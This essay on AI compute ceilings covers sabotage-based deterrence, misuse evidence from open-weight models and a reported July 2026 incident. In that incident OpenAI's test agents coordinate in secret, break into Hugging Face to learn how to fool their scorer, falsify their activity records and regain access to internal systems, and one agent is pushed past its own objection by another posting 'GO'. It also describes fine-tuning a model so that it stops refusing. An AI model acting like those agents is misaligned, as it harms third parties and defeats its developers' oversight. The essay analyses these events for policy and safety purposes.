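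Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular. A state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it would get them only if the threat already worked. He thinks a government might have to threaten targets that are easier to identify, such as assets unrelated to AI, and that doing so would be much more dangerous.

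Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. This is persuasive if states will threaten sabotage anyway, but Delaney is less sure that they will. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are one person's guesses, but if he is roughly right, a government that adopted the strategy might create a confrontation that would not otherwise happen.

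### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

After an attack, developers could restore a copy of the model saved earlier in training. Abecassis says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped development.

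In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related problem. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that ignores it, because protecting a project takes money and effort away from research and reveals the state's intentions. They add that the largest data centres are hard to put underground because they are so big and hot.

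This makes a good case for delay, which researchers could use to work on control. It doesn't show that sabotage would prevent a determined state from reaching superintelligence.

Other critics ask whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula for the point at which a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile:

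V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

V* is how large the prize must be to justify a strike, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike itself. If I is zero, a strike with a 50% chance of success needs a prize as large as D, and one with a 10% chance needs a prize nine times as large. A reliable ability to retaliate therefore makes striking first unattractive. According to the paper, the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence can't retaliate because the winner dominates it completely, and the loser also suffers if the winner fails to control its system.

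Wildeford and Delaney (2025) had earlier objected, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that retaliation would be unreliable and that it would be hard to tell who was behind an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard for their proposal, because the sabotage comes before the rival finishes and works even if nobody knows who did it. They are right about the difference, but it encourages governments to act early. A nuclear power can wait because it can still strike back after an attack, while a government that relies on sabotage has to act before a deadline it can't see.

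### The risk of war

Better security might make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyber attack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Delaney therefore lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies for someone who favours this kind of deterrence. For nonproliferation, the plan requires parameters to be safe from terrorists, but deterrence requires projects to remain open to foreign spies. A company could aim for security that stops criminals but not intelligence agencies, though a foreign agency that stole a model might then fail to protect it.

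Some American advisers favor other approaches. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter foreign theft and sabotage of American AI, with sanctions among the possible responses. This strategy would discourage the attacks that China would be expected to threaten under MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose reducing the danger by making the United States more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and reassurance to threats of preventive war.

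The political situation could also cause a limited act of sabotage to escalate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

### What a compute limit would add

Abecassis wants to draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A ceiling on training compute would also be an earlier line, and a clearer one than "recursion". Unlike a threat against a foreign project, a common ceiling would also restrain a state's own companies, which is necessary for someone worried about loss of control. It would help against terrorists too, by preventing the training of models that somebody might later publish or steal.

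Deterrence starts with a threat and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with an agreed limit, but the two plans would use many of the same measures. Governments would need to know where the chips are under either plan, and Hendrycks and Khoja already favour verifying chip locations and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. They also describe deterrence as a path towards enforceable agreements, and the draft agreement allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

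However, a ceiling on single training runs might not cover the recursion. AI systems doing research would use their compute on inference and on many separate experiments. A thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each would use 10^26 FLOP in total, yet none would exceed even MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. Governments would need other rules to limit the research, though a ceiling would still limit the models available to do it.

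Deterrence also affects where the ceiling should be. Breakout time is longer under a low ceiling, so governments could escalate more slowly from covert sabotage to open attack. But the threat of attack has to be believable, and few governments would risk a war with a nuclear power over a million-dollar training run, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would depend heavily on inspections and milder penalties. At 10^27 FLOP the threat would be easier to believe, but governments might have much less time to carry it out.

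## Open-weight models and the ceiling that misuse would require

The nonproliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* can't contain models whose parameters are public, so a compute ceiling meant to prevent misuse has to be low enough that nobody trains a dangerous model and then publishes it. How low depends on what open-weight models can already help people do, and on how quickly developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

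DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24. There appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the leading open-weight models of 2026, which come from Chinese companies: Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but its training compute also depends on how much data it was trained on and how many of those parameters it uses at each step.

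### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model further to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

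The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to spot mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It was still worse than human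 experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training in hacking hardly helped, and the model failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach the High level in biology or cyber attack, even after this training. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. But the testers had better training methods than most attackers would, so their failure to reach the High level is fairly good evidence about what people could do with the model in 2025.

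The study by Wallace and colleagues doesn't establish an upper limit on the model's dangerous capabilities, because they used small training datasets and simple supporting software, and didn't try to teach the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the steps in a real attack. They warn that a series of open models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

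The margin was probably small as well. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. If the same gap holds in biology, which nobody has shown, open models reached ChatGPT Agent's level by about March 2026.

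Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. An attacker could probably do both with far less compute than MIRI's draft agreement would allow for post-training.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A high score on a written test doesn't show that a model can help someone at a laboratory bench. AISI reports that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners do the work by hand. Luca Righetti, a co-author, had earlier suggested a randomised trial of this kind.

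The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

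Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results slightly favour the chatbots. In the chatbot group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using combined data from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated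 YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

The trial makes it unlikely that the chatbots of mid-2025 made the average beginner several times more likely to succeed. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, groups that work for a year, or the models of 2026. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The average can also be low when a few people are unusually able, and a biological attack may need only one such person.

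Hong and colleagues tested closed models whose developers don't publish their training compute, so the trial can't tie the danger to a particular number of FLOP. But those models included o3, which was generally stronger than the altered gpt-oss-120b, so gpt-oss-120b seems unlikely to have helped these beginners much more than the chatbots they had.

### How far open models trail in cyber attack

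Testers can measure cyber ability directly by having a model attempt attacks on a simulated network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

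AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and it matched closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. One simulation, an attack on a corporate network with about 20 computers, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, at roughly $46 an attempt.

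Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 soon afterwards. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together, and report in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When tested on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of them.

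One completed attack shows that an open-weight model can break into a small, poorly defended network once somebody gives it a way in. The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the tests don't show that the model could attack a well-run company. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to maximize their performance. It cautions that its results don't carry over to other areas, such as biology.

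AISI also warns against using the lag as a forecast. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest improvements over their predecessors that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November 2026, but open developers may not be able to make so large a jump on that schedule.

### A starting figure for the ceiling

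In the formula for comparing ceilings, D is the compute at which a feared capability appears with today's methods. These tests suggest that D differs between kinds of misuse. Open models can already help with attacks on badly defended networks, so no future ceiling will keep that ability from being available. If OpenAI's tests were sound, serious help for novices with biological weapons required more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods of 2025, but nobody has published evidence of how much more.

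A cautious government might assume that the biological danger begins just above gpt-oss-120b and set D at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. With the tenfold margin that Heim and Koessler suggest for later improvements, the ceiling would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the one MIRI proposed for a different reason. On these assumptions, preventing misuse does require a low ceiling, though not one much lower than MIRI's. The ceiling would also have to keep falling, which is the larger difficulty.

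### From the largest developers to everyone else

Pilz and colleagues explain why in a simple model. A developer's spending i buys an amount of compute that depends on the price of chips, f_h. The compute produces a level of performance that depends on how good the training methods are, f_a. Performance is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i))

At first, only the biggest spender can afford a dangerous capability, but as chips and methods improve, a company with a moderate budget can afford it too, and eventually so can an individual. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

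In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone has equal access to new methods and uses only AI models they trained themselves. They then relax both assumptions. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, which slows the spread of capabilities. Publishing a model's parameters speeds it up, because people who could never have afforded the training get the capability at once.

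Distillation, or training on a better model's output, also speeds up the spread of capabilities. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1, the first of the current reasoning models, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Within months, DeepSeek-R1 matched it on some tests with around a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute across a broad range of abilities, but thinks it can save much more compute for narrow ones.

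Distillation is a particular problem for a ceiling against misuse because a terrorist may want only a narrow ability. However, small distilled models tend to lose knowledge. When developers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters, the small model scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for the original. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 49%, compared with 72%. Help with a pathogen probably depends more on such knowledge than on skill at mathematics, so ability in biology may be harder to distill into a small model.

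### Two years of falling compute

Suppose a feared capability needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP today. The table shows how much it would need after two years at three rates of progress, and how long training such a model would take and what it would cost. The times assume 16 H100s, which take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, and the costs use MIRI's rough price.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s | Approximate cost |
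|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 13 months | $600,000 |
| 10× | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 weeks | $50,000 |
| 60× | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 day | $1,400 |

At all three rates, the requirement falls below 10^24 FLOP, the lowest ceiling that *How to Catch a GPU* found in any current proposal. A ceiling fixed at 10^24 would stop preventing the capability after about 18 months if the yearly gain is threefold, eight months if it is tenfold and five months if it is sixtyfold. These figures include no safety margin, and with a tenfold margin 10^24 would already be too high.

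Even if D were twenty times as large, so that the capability needed 10^26 FLOP today, the same decline would come only about two years and nine months later at the slowest rate and nine months later at the fastest.

The fastest rate is the most doubtful, but it measures how quickly developers catch up with existing models, which is what matters for misuse. Progress might slow if a ceiling stopped companies from training the large models that others learn from, although others could still learn from existing ones.

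A ceiling of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would be half the American threshold for biological models and would apply to every kind of AI. It would forbid training a new model on the scale of GPT-3, from 2020. With a ceiling of 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, inspectors would have to look for runs that a small business could finish over a weekend. That ceiling is about a seventh of the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues wanted to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

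Few terrorists would train such a model themselves, even if they could afford it, because training takes skill and downloading a published model is far easier. In practice, a low ceiling would mostly restrict companies and universities that publish models for ordinary purposes, although it is commonly described as aimed at non-state actors.

The ceiling could stay the same if governments stopped AI methods from improving, as MIRI's draft agreement tries to do. But they would then have to restrict research indefinitely to stop crimes that only a few people want to commit, which is much harder to justify than temporarily halting the development of superintelligence.

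### Toner's case for using the delay

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in response to *Superintelligence Strategy*. She agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists do enormous damage and that some of them will try, but she disagrees about the remedy. She concludes that governments should stop trying to indefinitely prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities.

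Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the most advanced systems and those aimed at a fixed level of capability. The most advanced systems need more compute each year, so a government can track them by watching a few very large projects. But the compute needed for a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox, falls each year, so the government would have to watch more and more people. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. The authorities would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

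Toner would rather use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when experts can see a dangerous capability coming and when it becomes widely available. Governments could spend that time helping power companies and hospitals secure their networks, stockpiling protective equipment, improving detection of new diseases and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

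Toner also accepts measures that lengthen the buffer, such as companies keeping their newest models private for a while and researchers testing for dangerous abilities early enough to give warning. A temporary ceiling could also lengthen it, although she doesn't propose one. In the example above, a ceiling of 10^24 would last 18 months or less, but that might be worth having if governments used the time well.

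AISI similarly describes the lag in cyber capabilities as preparation time for defenders. Four to seven months is enough time to fix many known software flaws, but very little time to replace the old equipment in a power grid. The buffer for biology may be longer. Toner thought it had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The laboratory trial suggests the buffer had not ended by the summer of 2025.

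Her argument covers only misuse. She is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems more capable than themselves, because they have no experience of anything similar. She thinks controls on advanced chips could far more realistically limit the number of leading developers than stop someone with eight chips in a basement. By her reasoning, a compute limit would address loss of control better than misuse, at least if the danger comes from the most advanced systems.

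### When defence is slower than attack

Toner's plan depends on defences that work and arrive in time. Pilz and colleagues doubt that they always will, especially in biology. Even with a very good protein model, defenders may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse model. And even if an AI system designs a vaccine quickly, defenders still have to make it and persuade people to take it.

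Toner concedes much of this. If AI advances very fast, several new threats might arrive at once, and the buffer for each might be too short. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She says she doesn't like society's chances in the fastest scenarios.

The reply gives a good reason to stop the most dangerous biological capabilities from spreading, if possible. It doesn't show that a ceiling would stop them for long, because the compute needed for a capability falls whether or not defenders are ready. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict particular lines of research if a capability favours attackers heavily enough, and they admit that even strict oversight of compute might not contain it. Someone who expects defences against pathogens to take decades may realistically have to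 choose either a ceiling backed by a broad research ban or controls at some other step toward an attack.

### Restricting release, filtering data and screening DNA

Governments could let companies train large models but stop them from publishing the parameters of dangerous ones. A company that keeps its model private can watch for suspicious requests, ban users and repair its safeguards, none of which it can do for copies on other people's computers.

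Society would lose less from a rule about release than from a ceiling, because people could still use the most capable models through their developers. But they would lose some benefits. AISI points out that open-weight models let users keep their data private and allow safety research that needs access to the parameters. The rule would also only delay the spread of a capability, because another developer could eventually train a similar model with less compute and publish it, or a thief could steal the original.

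The rule would need Chinese support, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, suggests that the United States and China should agree on common safeguards, so that criminals can't choose whichever country's models are less strict. His essay is in a collection from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the collection, supports cooperation on specific dangerous uses but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities.

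Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological content out of the data for gpt-oss-120b and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. The halving made little difference to the model's performance in biology. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction, and found that gpt-oss-120b did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

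Halving is a mild measure, so this is weak evidence about stricter filtering. But even a strictly filtered model could look up some of the missing information if its user gave it a web browser. Filtering would probably be less useful against cyber attacks, because a model that can find and repair software flaws has much of the knowledge it needs to exploit them. Unlike a ceiling, filtering can apply to a model of any size, and it leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact.

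Screening DNA orders works at a later stage. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence normally has to buy pieces of DNA, and the companies that make them can check what is ordered and by whom. Pilz and colleagues think that such checks, together with controls on laboratory equipment, could stop an attacker even if the necessary knowledge were available to everyone. Toner and Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings also recommend screening, which O'Hanlon would apply to people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA.

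The laboratory trial did not test this barrier, because the organisers gave participants their DNA fragments. More efficient training does not in itself weaken screening. But a single supplier that doesn't check its orders can undermine the checks made by others, and AI tools might help someone design a dangerous sequence that screeners don't recognise. Screening also does nothing about cyber attacks.

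For biological weapons, screening DNA orders looks like a better first choice than a ceiling. Screening still applies when someone uses an existing open-weight model, which a ceiling can't affect, and it burdens companies that sell DNA instead of everyone who trains an AI system. Cyber attacks involve no similar purchase to screen, so the main alternatives to a ceiling are delaying the release of the most capable models and repairing software flaws during the delay.

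## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the line between the two risks

A rule against publishing dangerous models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because most of it came from a model that OpenAI had never released. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. During a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, copies of a model that each use software tools to work through a task, broke into Hugging Face's computers without being told to.

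On 26 August, OpenAI described the attack in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR published the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report.

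### From a hacking test to a real attack

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of hacking ability. Each test gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data. On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on these tests. It intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It had also switched off some of the safeguards that apply to its customers, to measure the models' full ability.

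Some of the tests are probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tests that agents later discussed with one another were among these. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July one of them left a request for help where others could find it, and within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

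On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. They reached dozens of servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

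### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents had meanwhile turned to its internal research network, where they set off a security alert on 19 July. Investigators then found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

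There had been earlier signs. On 12 May, agents had started leaving one another messages during training, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. Early in July, the agents' activity disabled a shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, although the people leading the response had not understood that agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

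### What the agents were after

In late July, OpenAI and Hugging Face said that the agents had been looking for the answers to their tests (Fortune, 2026). METR came to a different conclusion after reading the agents' written reasoning. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tests. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

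METR based this partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver, and the two motives overlap enough that both accounts may be partly right.

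The agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. Some refused to take part, but over 90% of those already established on the message board joined in. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. It also found that about 7% of the agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. These falsifications were small experiments, apparently aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people.

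METR's findings are less certain than their detail suggests. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

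METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. OpenAI partly addressed the question about training by reviewing one training run behind the main model. It found that cheating and probing of computer systems had increased during the run, and that the model had sometimes received rewards for them.

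### Which fear the attack bears out

The attack was not misuse in the sense of people deliberately causing harm, because OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to hack only into the test software. The staff may have been careless, and a developer's carelessness is one way loss of control can happen.

The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intent. Loss of control also requires that people cannot reliably stop or correct the systems, which is harder to judge here. OpenAI began shutting down the tests within a day of the alert, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the main model. But it did not discover that its own agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended. Ending one group of runs also did not solve the problem, because on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain high-level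 access to OpenAI's systems.

"Temporary loss of control" seems a fair description of the attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case of a company losing control of its AI so badly that a person who did what the AI did would have committed a serious felony. OpenAI uses the term more cautiously, calling the attack a "warning shot" that shows loss-of-control incidents are now possible. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents were trying to escape permanently. They were trying to pass a test, and they depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running.

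The attack is also evidence about misuse, because a criminal would want the same abilities. OpenAI's technical report predicts that attackers will deliberately use groups of agents like these and calls this a credible near-term threat to companies. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, whereas Hugging Face was a working company protecting real systems.

### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

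In a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed that people stop separating misuse from misalignment, because AI systems are turning from tools into agents. A person misuses an agent by telling it to do something on its own. After that instruction, the agent's behavior may look the same as if it had chosen the task itself.

If an OpenAI employee had told the agents to break into Hugging Face and find out how the scorer worked, the records after that instruction could have looked much as they do now. Hugging Face would also have needed the same defences.

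Ngo also argues that the technical work on the two risks overlaps. A company needs much the same tools to monitor its models for misalignment as to monitor its customers for misuse. Detecting a model that will later switch to its own aims resembles detecting one in which a saboteur has planted a hidden trigger. One AI system persuading another to misbehave is similar to jailbreaking, in which a person words a request to get around a model's safeguards.

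Something close to that last case happened in July. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help whether the instructions come from an agent or a criminal. METR adds that if the filters OpenAI uses to stop customers from hacking had been on, they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

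Ngo thinks who is involved matters more for governance. Armed forces have built some of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss such weapons as something terrorists might make with an open-weight model. Someone worried about armies might want more open models, because armies will have powerful AI anyway and everyone else could use the open models for defence. He makes the same point about misalignment, since a misaligned system on one obscure server is a very different threat from one that a major military uses everywhere.

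He therefore suggests thinking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge. Small coalitions are a danger when AI spreads widely, and large ones when a few organisations control it. This division is more useful for deciding whom a compute ceiling should cover than the one between misuse and loss of control. If a government used its most advanced model to design a weapon, for example, that would be misuse, but only a limit on the largest developers could prevent it.

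### Why it still matters who intended the harm

The distinction between misuse and loss of control still matters to anyone deciding whom to restrain. If a criminal had directed the agents in the July attack, OpenAI could have closed the account and the police would have had a suspect. But no customer or criminal was behind the attack. The people who could have prevented it were mostly at OpenAI, and the useful remedies were changes to how the company trained, isolated and monitored its models.

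A company's size doesn't show whether it wants the problem solved. Ngo could reply that sorting by size still covers this case, because OpenAI is a large organisation and regulators can deal with it as one, but they would have to deal differently with a large company that had ordered the attack. OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand unedited records and shut the model down, while a company that had ordered the attack would have had good reason to hide the records and keep the model. A regulator can use OpenAI's own tests and reports, with some checking, but has to treat the other company as an opponent.

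The attack is also a poor fit for Ngo's category of a misaligned coalition. The group included no people, and although the agents collected logins and access to computers, they did so mostly to pass a test.

The distinction also affects which safeguards work. Identity checks and account bans don't help when no user is involved. OpenAI wants to reward models for reporting that a task is impossible, or for stopping safely, and that might well have prevented the attack. It would not stop an agent from carrying out a criminal's instructions when the task is possible. A model that never went beyond its instructions would not have attacked Hugging Face in July, but it might still attack the company if someone asked it to.

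Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for people who build monitoring systems and defend networks, since they can often ignore who started an attack. It is weaker for legislators, who have to decide whose conduct to regulate.

### What the attack implies for a ceiling

The training compute of the models involved isn't public. OpenAI says the main one was "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", but "scale" could mean parameter count or training compute, and neither OpenAI nor METR gives a FLOP figure for either model. Nobody outside the company can therefore say whether a ceiling of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP would have stopped OpenAI from training the models involved.

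A published figure for the training compute of these models would help more with misuse than with loss of control. That compute was enough for agents to break into a real company, at least when hundreds of them worked together. The figure would therefore be an upper limit on D in the formula for comparing ceilings, the compute at which that kind of cyber attack becomes possible. It would not be an upper limit for permanent loss of control, because people regained control. A system that could prevent them from doing so might need far more compute, or only different aims.

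The attack also shows that training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. The unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, although OpenAI calls the two comparable in scale. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which may explain the difference. OpenAI may also have started more copies of that model.

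OpenAI later found that models were over a hundred times less likely to attack computer systems during the test when they ran with the instructions and software it supplies to customers. Their training compute was the same in both conditions. A hundredfold reduction still might not be enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents, since in July a single message began to draw in the others.

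The compute used to run the models also mattered. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and METR thinks the group reached milestones that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone. A tester who examined one isolated agent would have underestimated what the models could do. This is a reason to build a larger safety margin into a training ceiling, or to set a separate limit on the compute used to run models, as Aguirre proposes.

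MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep running existing models because MIRI does not consider them dangerous enough to withdraw. In July 2026, agents running on one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private data out of Hugging Face. The attack fell far short of the catastrophe MIRI is concerned about, but it makes unrestricted use of existing models harder to defend.

The best argument for a ceiling on training compute is that in May, agents were already contacting one another and reaching the internet while OpenAI was still training the models. A rule that relies on testing a finished model would have applied too late to prevent this, whereas a ceiling applies before training begins.

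But better supervision during training might also have been enough. OpenAI says that its present monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, knowing what to look for, and the system depends on models writing down what they are about to do. Someone who expects them to keep doing so could respond to the attack with strict rules for training and testing instead of a compute ceiling, but anyone who expects more capable models to leave their plans out of their written reasoning has a reason to want a ceiling. That ceiling might be set below the compute used to train these models, which OpenAI would first have to disclose.

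## What each ceiling requires of verification

If governments set a ceiling below the compute that OpenAI's latest models needed, each would want to check that companies in the other countries were keeping to it. How hard that is depends heavily on the ceiling they choose. A cluster of 10,000 chips takes little more than a day to reach 10^24 FLOP but over three years to reach 10^27.

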